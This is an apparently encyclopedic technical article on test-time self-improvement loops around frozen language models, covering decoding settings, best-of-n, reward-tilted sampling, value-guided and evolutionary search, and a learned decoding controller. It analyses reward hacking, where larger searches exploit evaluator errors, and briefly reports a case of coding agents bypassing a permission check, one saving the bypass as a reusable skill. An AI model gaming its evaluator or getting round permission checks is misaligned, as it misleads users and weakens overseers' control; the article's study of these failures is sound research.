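# Recursive self-improvement at test time: evaluation-guided decoding with frozen model weights

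## What can change in an AI system whose model weights are frozen?

Some researchers use the name "recursive self-improvement at test time" for a loop built around an AI model. The model produces an output, an evaluator scores it, and the score changes how the system produces the next output. The model's weights stay as its developers trained them. "Test time", or inference time, is when people use a trained model. Such loops are attractive partly because retraining a large model is expensive. They also resemble, at least in outline, an old idea about machines that make themselves more capable. How closely they resemble it depends on which parts of the system the score can change.

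### From a prompt to a text

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picked "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. A 500-token answer takes 500 of these steps. Every probability depends on all the text before it, so the prompt, which is the text the user supplies, has a large effect on the answer.

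Weights, a term that usually includes biases, are the numbers a network uses to turn incoming text into probabilities. Training adjusts these numbers, but Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while it processes a text. A few worked examples in the prompt can still make the model better at a task. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context.

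### Temperature and top-p

Decoding is the step from probabilities to text, and it has settings of its own. For each token w the network first computes a raw score z(w). The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides give the standard formula for turning raw scores into probabilities at a temperature T:

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(w′)/T)

The sum runs over every token w′ in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the result is the model's ordinary distribution. Any other temperature is equivalent to raising each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 therefore shift probability towards tokens that were already likely, and temperatures above 1 shift it towards rare ones. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Text Generation* that very peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and very flat ones to incoherent text.

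Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, taking the fewest whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose only three tokens can follow "The river is": "rising" with probability 0.6, "high" with 0.3 and "calm" with 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing by that total gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead. The last column of the table shows the result of applying a top-p of 0.85 after the temperature.

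| Temperature | "rising" | "high" | "calm" | After top-p of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 |

At the highest temperature, the probabilities of "rising" and "high" add up to only 0.81, which is below the cutoff, so "calm" can still be sampled. If the river has just burst its banks, choosing "calm" makes the sentence false, even though the weights have not changed.

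Sensible adjustments can have small effects on real tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) tests the repetition penalty, which makes tokens already used less likely, on Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. Raising the penalty from 1.0 to 1.08 increased average accuracy from 65.97% to 67.15% and shortened the average answer by 388 tokens out of about 17,500. The experimenters picked 1.08 because it performed best among several values on that same test, so luck may account for part of the gain.

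Some users can no longer change these settings. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k (a cut-off at a fixed number of tokens) as unsupported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a similar service, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default. Users of these models can set a level of "effort" instead. An outsider building a feedback loop around such a model has to adjust something other than the sampling settings.

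### Everything outside the weights

There is plenty to work on. The controller is the changeable part outside the frozen model that decides how the model runs, and it can include any of the following:

- decoding settings, such as temperature, top-p and the repetition penalty
- the number of attempts, since software can draw one answer or a hundred from the same model and keep whichever does best on some test
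- the search rule, which decides which unfinished texts to extend, which to drop and when to go back
- the prompt, with its instructions, examples and possibly the model's own earlier attempts
- memory: notes that the system keeps outside the model and copies into later prompts
- tools that the system can call, such as a search engine or a program that runs code
- harness code, the ordinary software that assembles each prompt, operates the tools and calls the model again
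- a small separate network with weights of its own, which sets one or more of the other items.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the model from its surroundings in much the same way. It describes an agent as a language model and a harness, which comprises tools, context, memory, skills and executable code. (A skill is a saved set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached.) The small separate network fits this division less neatly. In *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained one to set temperature and top-p while the language model stayed fixed. Because that network learns by adjusting its own weights, "frozen" describes only the main model.

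The items on the list also differ in how much computation they use and what lasting changes they make. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that use more computation on an answer from methods that update some stored state. Drawing a hundred attempts takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as drawing one, and leaves the system unchanged. Writing a note to memory takes almost no computation, yet it can alter every later answer that draws on the note. The survey does not count every change of state as learning. For example, a model's internal record of the text grows with each token it generates, but that is ordinary operation. Learning, in the survey's sense, requires that information from use drives an update to a part of the system designated as writable, and that the system then uses the updated part.

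### The loop in symbols

Let θ stand for the frozen model and cₜ for the controller at round t. Together they produce an output yₜ. An evaluator e gives the output a score, and an update rule U turns the old controller and the score into a new controller:

sₜ = e(yₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ, sₜ)

The symbol θ has no subscript because the weights are the same in every round. The score sₜ may be a single number or a short report with several entries. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model, or the same model with a different prompt. A system with an outside evaluator can still be called self-improving. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, allow for separate critics and verifiers, provided that the loop runs without continuing human correction. U can be as simple as "lower the temperature if the score is poor" or as elaborate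 as a second language model that rewrites the prompt.

A system might have to summarise a 2,000-word article about a flood in about 100 words, starting with a controller c₀ that has a temperature of 1.1 and a one-line prompt. In this example, the evaluator marks each summary out of ten. It gives one point for each of five key terms from the article that appear in the summary, and up to three for length, with one point off for every full 20 words above or below the target. It gives one more point for avoiding repetition and one for ending on a complete sentence. These criteria resemble parts of the score that Bhardwaj and colleagues used for summaries. The largest part of their score, overlap with a reference summary, is left out because a new article has no reference summary.

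The first output, y₀, runs to 140 words, contains three of the five terms and breaks off in mid-sentence. It earns three points for terms, one for length, one for avoiding repetition and none for its ending, so s₀ = 5. The rule U then produces c₁ by lowering the temperature to 0.7 and adding two lines to the prompt, one naming the missing terms and one setting a limit of 100 words. The same θ produces y₁, which has 95 words, four of the terms and a proper ending, so s₁ = 9. Because this score is above the threshold of 8, U leaves the controller unchanged (c₂ = c₁) and the system returns y₁ to the user.

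The rise from 5 to 9 is weak evidence that U helped, because sampling is random and a second draw under c₀ might also have scored 9. A better test would run both controllers many times on many articles, giving each controller the same amount of computation. The evaluator is also flawed, because a summary that used all five terms could score a perfect 10 even if it got every fact about them wrong.

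This U also adopts c₁ before it has been tested. Zhou and colleagues describe a more cautious round, in which the system builds a candidate version, gets feedback on it, and only then decides which version to keep.

### How far the score reaches

In the summarising example, the score affected only the next attempt at the same article. Feedback can also have a shorter or much longer reach.

Within one output, a score for the text so far can influence later tokens. Across attempts at one task, feedback changes the prompt or settings for the next attempt, as U did with the flood article. Across tasks, the system saves something, such as a note that summaries of news articles need an explicit word limit, and applies it to new articles. Feedback can also change U itself, the rule the system uses to update. U then needs its own subscript, since Uₜ₊₁ may differ from Uₜ. *Dalek* (2026) gives a program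 named STOP as a minimal case, in which an improver that edits other programs receives its own code to edit while the model's weights stay unchanged.

Other researchers divide changes in similar ways. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish among local improvement (which covers the two shortest reaches), persistent adaptation, and recursive development, in which the procedures for generating, judging or admitting updates change. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly separates changes to one answer, to a reusable component, and to the mechanism that generates later changes. Neither scheme classifies a change by which part of the controller it affects. For example, a system can discard a prompt after one attempt or save it and use it for a year.

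An episode is the period of use after which a system returns to its starting state. Which changes remain depends on where the episode ends.

| Reach of feedback | What the score changes | What survives the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Within one output | The tokens still to come | The finished text |
| Across attempts at one task | Prompt or settings for the next attempt | The chosen answer; the controller returns to c₀ |
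| Across tasks | Saved notes, skills, code or a small network | Those saved parts, until someone deletes or replaces them |
| Into U | The rule that makes the changes | The revised rule, if the system saves it |

θ retains nothing in any of the four rows. Deleting the saved files returns the system to c₀, however long it has been running, and copying them to another machine that runs the same model transfers the improvement. Developers sometimes collect the records of such loops and later train a model on them. Niu and colleagues attribute the resulting gain to training if it becomes available only through that later training run.

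Builders choose how long an update lasts separately from how much evidence goes into it. A system can revise its notes after a single task and keep the revision indefinitely, or study a long series of attempts and then discard everything. According to Niu and colleagues, frequent resets stop errors from spreading, while long retention lets the system reuse experience but exposes it to stale or contaminated memory. Gong and colleagues illustrate the danger with two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One agent gives an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other saves the method as a skill, earns a high score for the task, and reuses the skill in later work.

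### Recursive self-improvement

The idea behind the term "recursive self-improvement" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" once people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. The best-known version of his argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is that if a machine far surpasses people in every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it can design better machines than people can, and its successors can do the same in turn. The term is now used much more broadly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, which may run through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers together, without any single program rewriting itself. Zhou and colleagues apply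 the term to any system that modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the updated version both for later tasks and for further changes to itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* uses it for repeated training of a model's weights, in which each new version serves as teacher for the next. Bhardwaj and colleagues see a "recursive improvement lens" as fitting a loop that starts and ends within the writing of one summary. Researchers disagree about whether such a brief process, built around a model that never changes, should share a name with the one Good described.

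## How does a score steer the text that a frozen model produces?

The simplest method is to ask a frozen model the same question several times and keep the highest-scoring answer. Other methods score unfinished text, or use scores to choose which earlier answers to build on. All of these methods shift probability among answers the model could already have produced, so their success depends on how often the model produces a good answer and whether the evaluator scores good answers above bad ones.

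### Best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, software collects n independent answers to a prompt x from the model. An evaluator gives each answer y a score r(x, y), and the software returns the answer with the highest score.

Coverage is the chance that at least one of the n answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, all n are wrong with probability (1−p)^n, so coverage is 1−(1−p)^n. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will produce at least one correct solution in 20 attempts with probability 1−0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100 attempts, coverage is over 99%. Rarer successes need far more sampling. If p is one in a thousand, 20 attempts give a coverage of only about 2%.

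The evaluator must still recognise the correct answer when it appears, because picking one of the 20 answers at random would bring accuracy back down to 5%. If the evaluator passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the software chooses at random among those that pass, accuracy is about 45% with 20 attempts. It can never exceed about 51%, however many more answers the model writes, because 95% of answers are wrong. This means 4.75% of all answers are wrong but pass, compared with the 5% that are correct.

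### The reward-tilted distribution

A designer usually wants high scores without straying too far from the base model (the frozen model with no guidance), whose ordinary answers are at least fluent. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new distribution q and the base distribution π, KL(q‖π) is the average of ln(q(y|x)/π(y|x)) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The designer's problem is to find the q that maximises

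E_q[r(x,y)] − β·KL(q‖π)

where E_q is the average over answers drawn from q, and β sets the price of straying. The solution is the reward-tilted distribution, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give in this form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

The proof is short. Let Z be the sum of the right-hand side over all answers, so that dividing by Z turns the products into probabilities. Rearranging the definition gives r = β·ln(π*/π) + β·ln Z. Putting this into the designer's objective and collecting terms leaves

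β·ln Z − β·KL(q‖π*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals π*, so π* is the only distribution that maximizes the objective. Fine-tuning often optimizes the same objective by changing the weights.

For a small example, take three possible answers and set β to 0.5, so that exp(r/β) is exp(2r).

| Answer | Base probability | Score | exp(r/β) | Product | Tilted probability |
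|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 13% |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 35% |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 52% |

Answer C becomes about ten times as likely, and the average score rises from 0.35 to 1.38. Always returning C would give an average score of 2, but subtracting the penalty for departing from the base model would leave 0.50, compared with 0.83 for the tilted distribution. A higher β keeps the result closer to the base model. At β = 2, the three answers have probabilities of 56%, 33% and 11%.

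If we add an answer D with a base probability of zero and a score of 100, its product is 0 × exp(200), which is still zero. No score, however high, can make the system produce an answer that the base model never gives. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to every token, so exact zeros come mainly from cut-offs such as top-p. But no ordinary search would find an answer with a probability of one in a trillion.

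Software cannot sample from π* directly, because computing Z would mean scoring every possible answer. Best-of-n is a rough substitute, and its divergence from the base model has a simple limit. Replace each score with its percentile u, a number from 0 to 1 that gives its rank among the base model's answers. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out, the winner of n draws has a percentile with density n·u^(n−1), where a single draw has density 1. The divergence is therefore the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over winners, which is ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, so

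KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

The formula is exact if no two answers tie, and an upper bound otherwise. It gives 2.05 for n = 20 and only 5.24 for n = 512. Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as before, since an answer has to appear in the sample to be chosen.

A variant called soft best-of-n comes closer to the tilted distribution. It draws n answers as before, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), so it usually, but not always, picks the highest-scoring answer.

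### Guidance during writing

Best-of-n generates n complete answers even when most of them went wrong in the first sentence. Value-guided decoding uses the evaluator's signal earlier, through a value function V that estimates from an unfinished text how well the finished text will score. At each step, the software multiplies the model's probability for each candidate token by exp(V/β), where V is the value of the text with that token added, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

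In the earlier example of "The river is", "calm" had a probability of 10%. If the flood has passed, a good value function might give "calm" a value of 1 and "rising" and "high" values of 0. With β = 0.5, the probability of "calm" rises to 45% before the model has written another word.

This procedure would reproduce π* exactly if V were β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the text. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with their length, so researchers train a second network to estimate V. They usually train it on text that the base model generated without guidance. Guidance then steers the model toward kinds of text that were rare in the training data, where the network's estimates are worse.

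Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, tackle this problem with a method called Iterative Value Refinement:

1. The base model writes four answers to each training prompt.
2. A reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to score answers, scores each finished answer.
3. The value network learns to predict that final score from every partial version of the answer.
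4. The value network guides the base model as it writes new answers, and steps 2 and 3 repeat on those.

The language model stays frozen while the value network, itself a language model of about one billion parameters, learns from text that its own earlier version helped produce.

Liu and colleagues also use the value network in a tree search called blockwise beam search. The software keeps B unfinished texts, samples B short continuations of each, ranks the resulting B² texts by value and keeps the best B. With B = 4, it compares 16 texts at every step and drops 12.

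In this search, the average reward for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 3.2 for the base model to 4.25 with one round of value training and 4.3 with two. Extra rounds helped more in multi-turn dialogue, where the reward was about 2.8 after one round, 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a value network at all, and the third round added little.

These rewards come from the kind of signal that the value network learned to predict, so they cannot show whether the text improved in any other way. As a separate check, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare guided dialogue with the base model's. GPT-4 chose the guided version 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO, a method that fine-tunes the language model itself. They estimated that training the value network took half as much computation as DPO, but eight times as much as two simpler value-guided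 methods.

A value network can also guide models other than the one it learned from. Liu and colleagues trained one on a three-billion-parameter model's answers and used it to guide an eight-billion-parameter model, raising the larger model's average reward on an instruction-following task from 7.67 to 20.42. The network still selects only among continuations the base model is likely to write, so the method cannot find good answers that lie entirely outside that model's typical output, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

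### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of finished answers, selects some of the better ones as "parents", and puts these into the prompt so that the model can write improved versions. Most such systems need a numerical score, which is hard to obtain for many tasks. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead shows the same frozen model two answers at a time and asks it which is better.

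To turn these verdicts into scores, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of matches. Each answer i has an unknown quality θᵢ, and the chance that it beats answer j is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two equally good answers each win half the time, and a lead of 1 in quality gives a 73% chance of winning. After every batch of comparisons, the software estimates each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a random value for each answer from its range of plausible qualities and matches up the answers with the highest draws. This technique, called Thompson sampling, concentrates comparisons on answers that might be the best rather than those that have clearly lost. The software picks parents in a similar way and shows the model their estimated qualities. Because language models can favour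 whichever answer comes first, the software requests each verdict twice, with the order swapped, and ignores both verdicts if they disagree.

Karlekar and colleagues tested this on 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems from the MathBench benchmark, using a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in ten rounds and reached 94% by round 64, 22 points above the next best method. On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a larger Gemma model reached 37.4%, over 12 points above the other iterative methods.

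The search takes a lot of computation because it generates 12 new answers per round to each mathematics problem, or 768 by round 64, and must also run the comparisons. On the programming problems, it was partly guided by outside feedback, since all the iterative methods could run between one and four public tests. Best-of-n with the same pairwise comparisons did much worse on MathBench, which suggests that building on earlier answers helped, although the methods in the study did not all have equal computing budgets. Karlekar and colleagues warn that the method will amplify any consistent bias in the model's judgments, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones.

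### When more search makes answers worse

The imperfect evaluator in the best-of-n example limited accuracy, but evaluator errors do more harm when some wrong answers score higher than every correct one, because a larger sample is more likely to include such an answer. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are correct and one in 200 is a trap, meaning a wrong answer that the evaluator rates above all the correct ones. Best-of-n succeeds only if the sample contains a correct answer and no traps, which has probability 0.995^n − 0.945^n.

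| n | Sample contains a correct answer | Best-of-n returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 58% |
| 47 | 91% | 72% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 8% |

The average score keeps rising down the table. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

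Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-n answers has at most one turning point as n grows. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to rise steadily, to fall from the start, or to fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how the evaluator's scores relate to true quality, especially near the top of the score range.

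Huang and colleagues put a limit on the loss. Let ε² be the evaluator's average squared error on the base model's ordinary answers, R the highest possible reward, and C a number that is large when the base model seldom gives the good answers. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n falls short of those good answers by at most

R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term shrinks as n grows, because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because the sample includes more unusual answers, which the evaluator may badly misjudge. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the second term reaches 1 at n = 100, and the limit no longer rules out any possible loss. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow this way. They show that even with the ideal n, the loss from best-of-n can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a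 loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Experiments show the same rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from a three-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to pick one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

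In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond's and David's amounts is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. The top-ranked answer halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50 after a long, orderly series of steps.

Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called caution, which lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model scores reliably, so the software subtracts a penalty proportional to the error. The table gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

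| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Penalizing unusual answers dropped the laundry answer to 996th place. On the two harder benchmarks, though, the software did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model's score, which suggests that the reward model was poor on those tasks. The penalty will also count against correct solutions that are unusual.

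Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which an answer's weight grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. Applied to answers A, B and C with β = 0.5, their rule gives 21%, 57.5% and 21.5%. The rare top scorer, the answer most likely to rank where it does because of an evaluator's mistake, gets about a fifth of the probability, compared with half under the tilted distribution. The β in their rule multiplies a different measure of divergence, so the two results are only loosely comparable. They prove that, for any fixed β, performance cannot fall below a set level however large n becomes. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative in practice and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

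Choosing n well is one remedy. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the n at which true quality peaks, or the equivalent setting for soft best-of-n. It needs true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a better evaluator that is impractical to use every time. The peak can come at a small n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16. A quarter of the preference labels used to train the reward model were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

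Most of these measurements come from small language models and modest reward models. Huang and colleagues' formula implies that a more accurate evaluator should move the peak to a larger n. An evaluator that never rates a wrong answer above a correct one would remove the peak.

### Which evaluators to trust

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed 1,250 papers and ranked the evaluators they found from most to least reliable:

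1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, accept an answer only if it follows from fixed logical rules.
2. Execution feedback comes from running a program against tests or benchmarks.
3. Learned judges include reward models and language models that grade answers.
4. Intrinsic signals come from the model's own behaviour, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers.

With a proof checker, best-of-n's accuracy can equal its coverage because no false proof passes, though the formal statement must still express the intended problem. Tests let some errors through. LiveCodeBench problems typically have three public tests and 25 hidden ones, so a program can pass every test available to the search and still be wrong. Learned judges have biases that a search can exploit, and the laundry answer shows the usual one, a preference for long, tidy explanations. Intrinsic signals take little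 compute and are available for any task, but a model that is confidently wrong will tend to confirm its own mistake.

Chen and colleagues observe that systems with more reliable evaluators have shown stronger self-improvement. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that discovered new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms, score every candidate by running it as a program. As a contrasting case, Chen and colleagues cite the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, but the answers began to change again after a single verification step in round three. The result is not conclusive, because a loop that has already found the right answer should also stop changing.

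Chen and colleagues call the ranking a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and *Duel-Evolve* fits it poorly. The same model wrote and judged the answers to the mathematics problems, yet accuracy rose by 37 points. Comparing two worked solutions may be much easier than producing a correct one, and the software combined many comparisons, which averages out random mistakes but not shared biases. The gain from a search therefore depends on the task and on how the software uses the signal, as well as on the type of evaluator.

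### What twenty times the computation buys

Few studies give competing methods the same computing budget. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, did so for 34 configurations of four methods, none of which uses an outside checker:

- Self-consistency samples several answers and takes a vote.
- Self-refinement has the model criticise and revise its own answer.
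- Debate runs several copies of the model, which read one another's answers and revise their own.
- Mixture-of-agents has several copies propose answers, then passes these through further layers of copies that combine them.

The main test used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The model scored 64.3% when it answered once with step-by-step reasoning. The best configuration of mixture-of-agents reached 71.4%, 7.1 points higher, using about 20 times the computation. Debate peaked at 70.0% and self-consistency at 68.7%, where it levelled off after about ten samples. Self-refinement scored below the single answer at every setting, despite using more computation.

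With 1,000 questions, each of these accuracies has a margin of error of about three points. The gain over a single answer is clearly real, but the order of the top two methods is less certain, and the score of the best of 34 configurations will be partly due to luck.

Extra computation helped most on hard questions. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted questions by how often the model solved them in 20 single attempts. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on the easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hard ones, averaged over the configurations that used 15 to 20 times the computation. Voting is of limited use on hard questions because it picks the most common answer, and the correct one may appear only once or twice. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest sending only the harder questions to the methods that use more computation. They also found that a single answer from a larger model can be a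 better use of computation than extensive search with a smaller one.

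## What happened when a small learned controller was given the decoding settings?

Writing twenty answers to keep one multiplies the computation needed for every question. It takes less computation to write a single answer and adjust the temperature and top-p from one token to the next. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small network to make these adjustments for summaries, and they call it "a natural substrate for recursive self-improvement at test-time". The Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, lists their work among its 110 *Accepted Papers* (2026), along with *Duel-Evolve*.

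### One decision per token

Bhardwaj and colleagues treat decoding as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of choices made in sequence. The agent is the controller, and each token is one step. At each step, the controller observes a state and takes an action, which influences the next state, and rewards measure how well it did. An episode is one summary, which ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

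The state has four parts:

- the model's final-layer activations, averaged over the text
- the 50 highest raw scores for the next token
- the length of the text so far
- the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly the model spreads them.

The probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the words after "The river is" have an entropy of 0.82 on a scale from 0 (one token has all the probability) to 1 (all tokens are equally likely). The controller adds little work because the language model already computes most of this information.

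Each action sets a temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and a top-p between 0.8 and 1.0. A two-layer network with a hidden size of 256 takes the state as input and outputs a bell curve for each setting. The software draws a number from each curve and converts it to the allowed range, so a draw of zero gives the midpoints, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The random draws vary the settings slightly during training.

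### Learning from scored summaries

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the controller. The controller adjusts the decoding settings as the model writes a summary, the software scores the summary, and PPO makes the choices that led to better-than-expected scores more likely. The expected score comes from a value function, which learns to predict the score from the state. The advantage A estimates how much better an action turned out than that prediction.

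Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated controller, divided by its probability under the controller that took it. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If A is 2, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 raises this quantity from 2 to 2.4, but raising it further to 1.5 adds nothing. Without the limit, one lucky summary could pull the controller far towards the settings that happened to produce it.

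Each training run used 100 prompts from one of three datasets: book chapters (BookSum), scientific articles (arXiv) and how-to guides (WikiHow). Each dataset was paired with two frozen models, IBM's Granite-3.3 (two billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (half a billion), for six combinations in all.

The score has five parts, which the software adds up and rescales to run from 0 to 1.

| Part of the score | Weight or size | What it depends on |
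|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.5 | Overlap with a reference summary |
| Length | 0.2 | Distance from a target length based on the source |
| Coverage | 0.1, with a cap | Use of the source's words of more than four letters |
| Repetition | A penalty | Whether more than 30% of the words are repeats |
| Ending | −0.05 | Whether closing punctuation is missing |

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, ignoring any words in between. Suppose the reference summary is "the river flooded the old town" and the model writes "the river never flooded the town". The model's sentence contradicts the reference, but the two share five of their six words in order, so the usual version of ROUGE-L gives a high score of 2 × 5/(6 + 6), or 0.83.

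### Higher scores in all six settings

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the learned controller with two fixed rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and static sampling uses a temperature of 0.3 throughout. The last column shows how much the average score changed between the first and last checks during training.

| Model and dataset | Greedy | Static | Learned | Gain over static | Change in training |
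|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, WikiHow | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.390 | 0.021 | +22.88% |
| Granite, arXiv | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | 0.078 | −4.38% |
| Granite, BookSum | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.277 | 0.065 | +22.06% |
| Qwen, WikiHow | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.204 | 0.064 | −43.60% |
| Qwen, arXiv | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.226 | 0.052 | +54.09% |
| Qwen, BookSum | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.147 | 0.064 | +57.14% |

The learned controller scored highest every time, but some of the percentages make its gains look larger than they are. Qwen's 950% improvement over greedy decoding on BookSum is a rise of only 0.133 from a score close to zero. A fixed temperature of 0.3 achieves just over half of that rise without any learning.

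Bhardwaj and colleagues say that scientific summaries are formulaic and therefore benefit less from adaptive decoding than book chapters and how-to guides do. Their results for Qwen fit that explanation, but Granite's gain over static sampling was larger on arXiv than on either of the other datasets, and nearly four times its gain on WikiHow.

### What produced the gains?

The score in the table is the one the controller learned to maximise. Bhardwaj and colleagues report no human ratings or checks of factual accuracy, so the results show that training raised the score, but not whether readers would prefer the summaries.

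The controller's gains probably came mainly from the length, repetition and punctuation terms in the score, which a change of temperature can easily affect. Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained the controller for Granite on arXiv using only ROUGE-L, the part of the score that compares the summary with a reference. It scored 0.169, against 0.170 for static sampling. When they removed only the coverage bonus, the controller scored 0.349 against 0.275, almost the same advantage as with the full score. They conclude that overlap alone is too poor a measure of quality to train on. Temperature and top-p may also have little influence on how closely a summary matches its reference.

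The choice of baseline is another weakness. In all six settings, going from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.3 raised the score. A temperature of 0.7 might have raised it further, but Bhardwaj and colleagues tested no fixed temperature above 0.3, which they chose as a conservative setting for summaries. The controller could go as high as 1.2, so its advantage may come from using higher temperatures in general rather than from changing them at the right moments.

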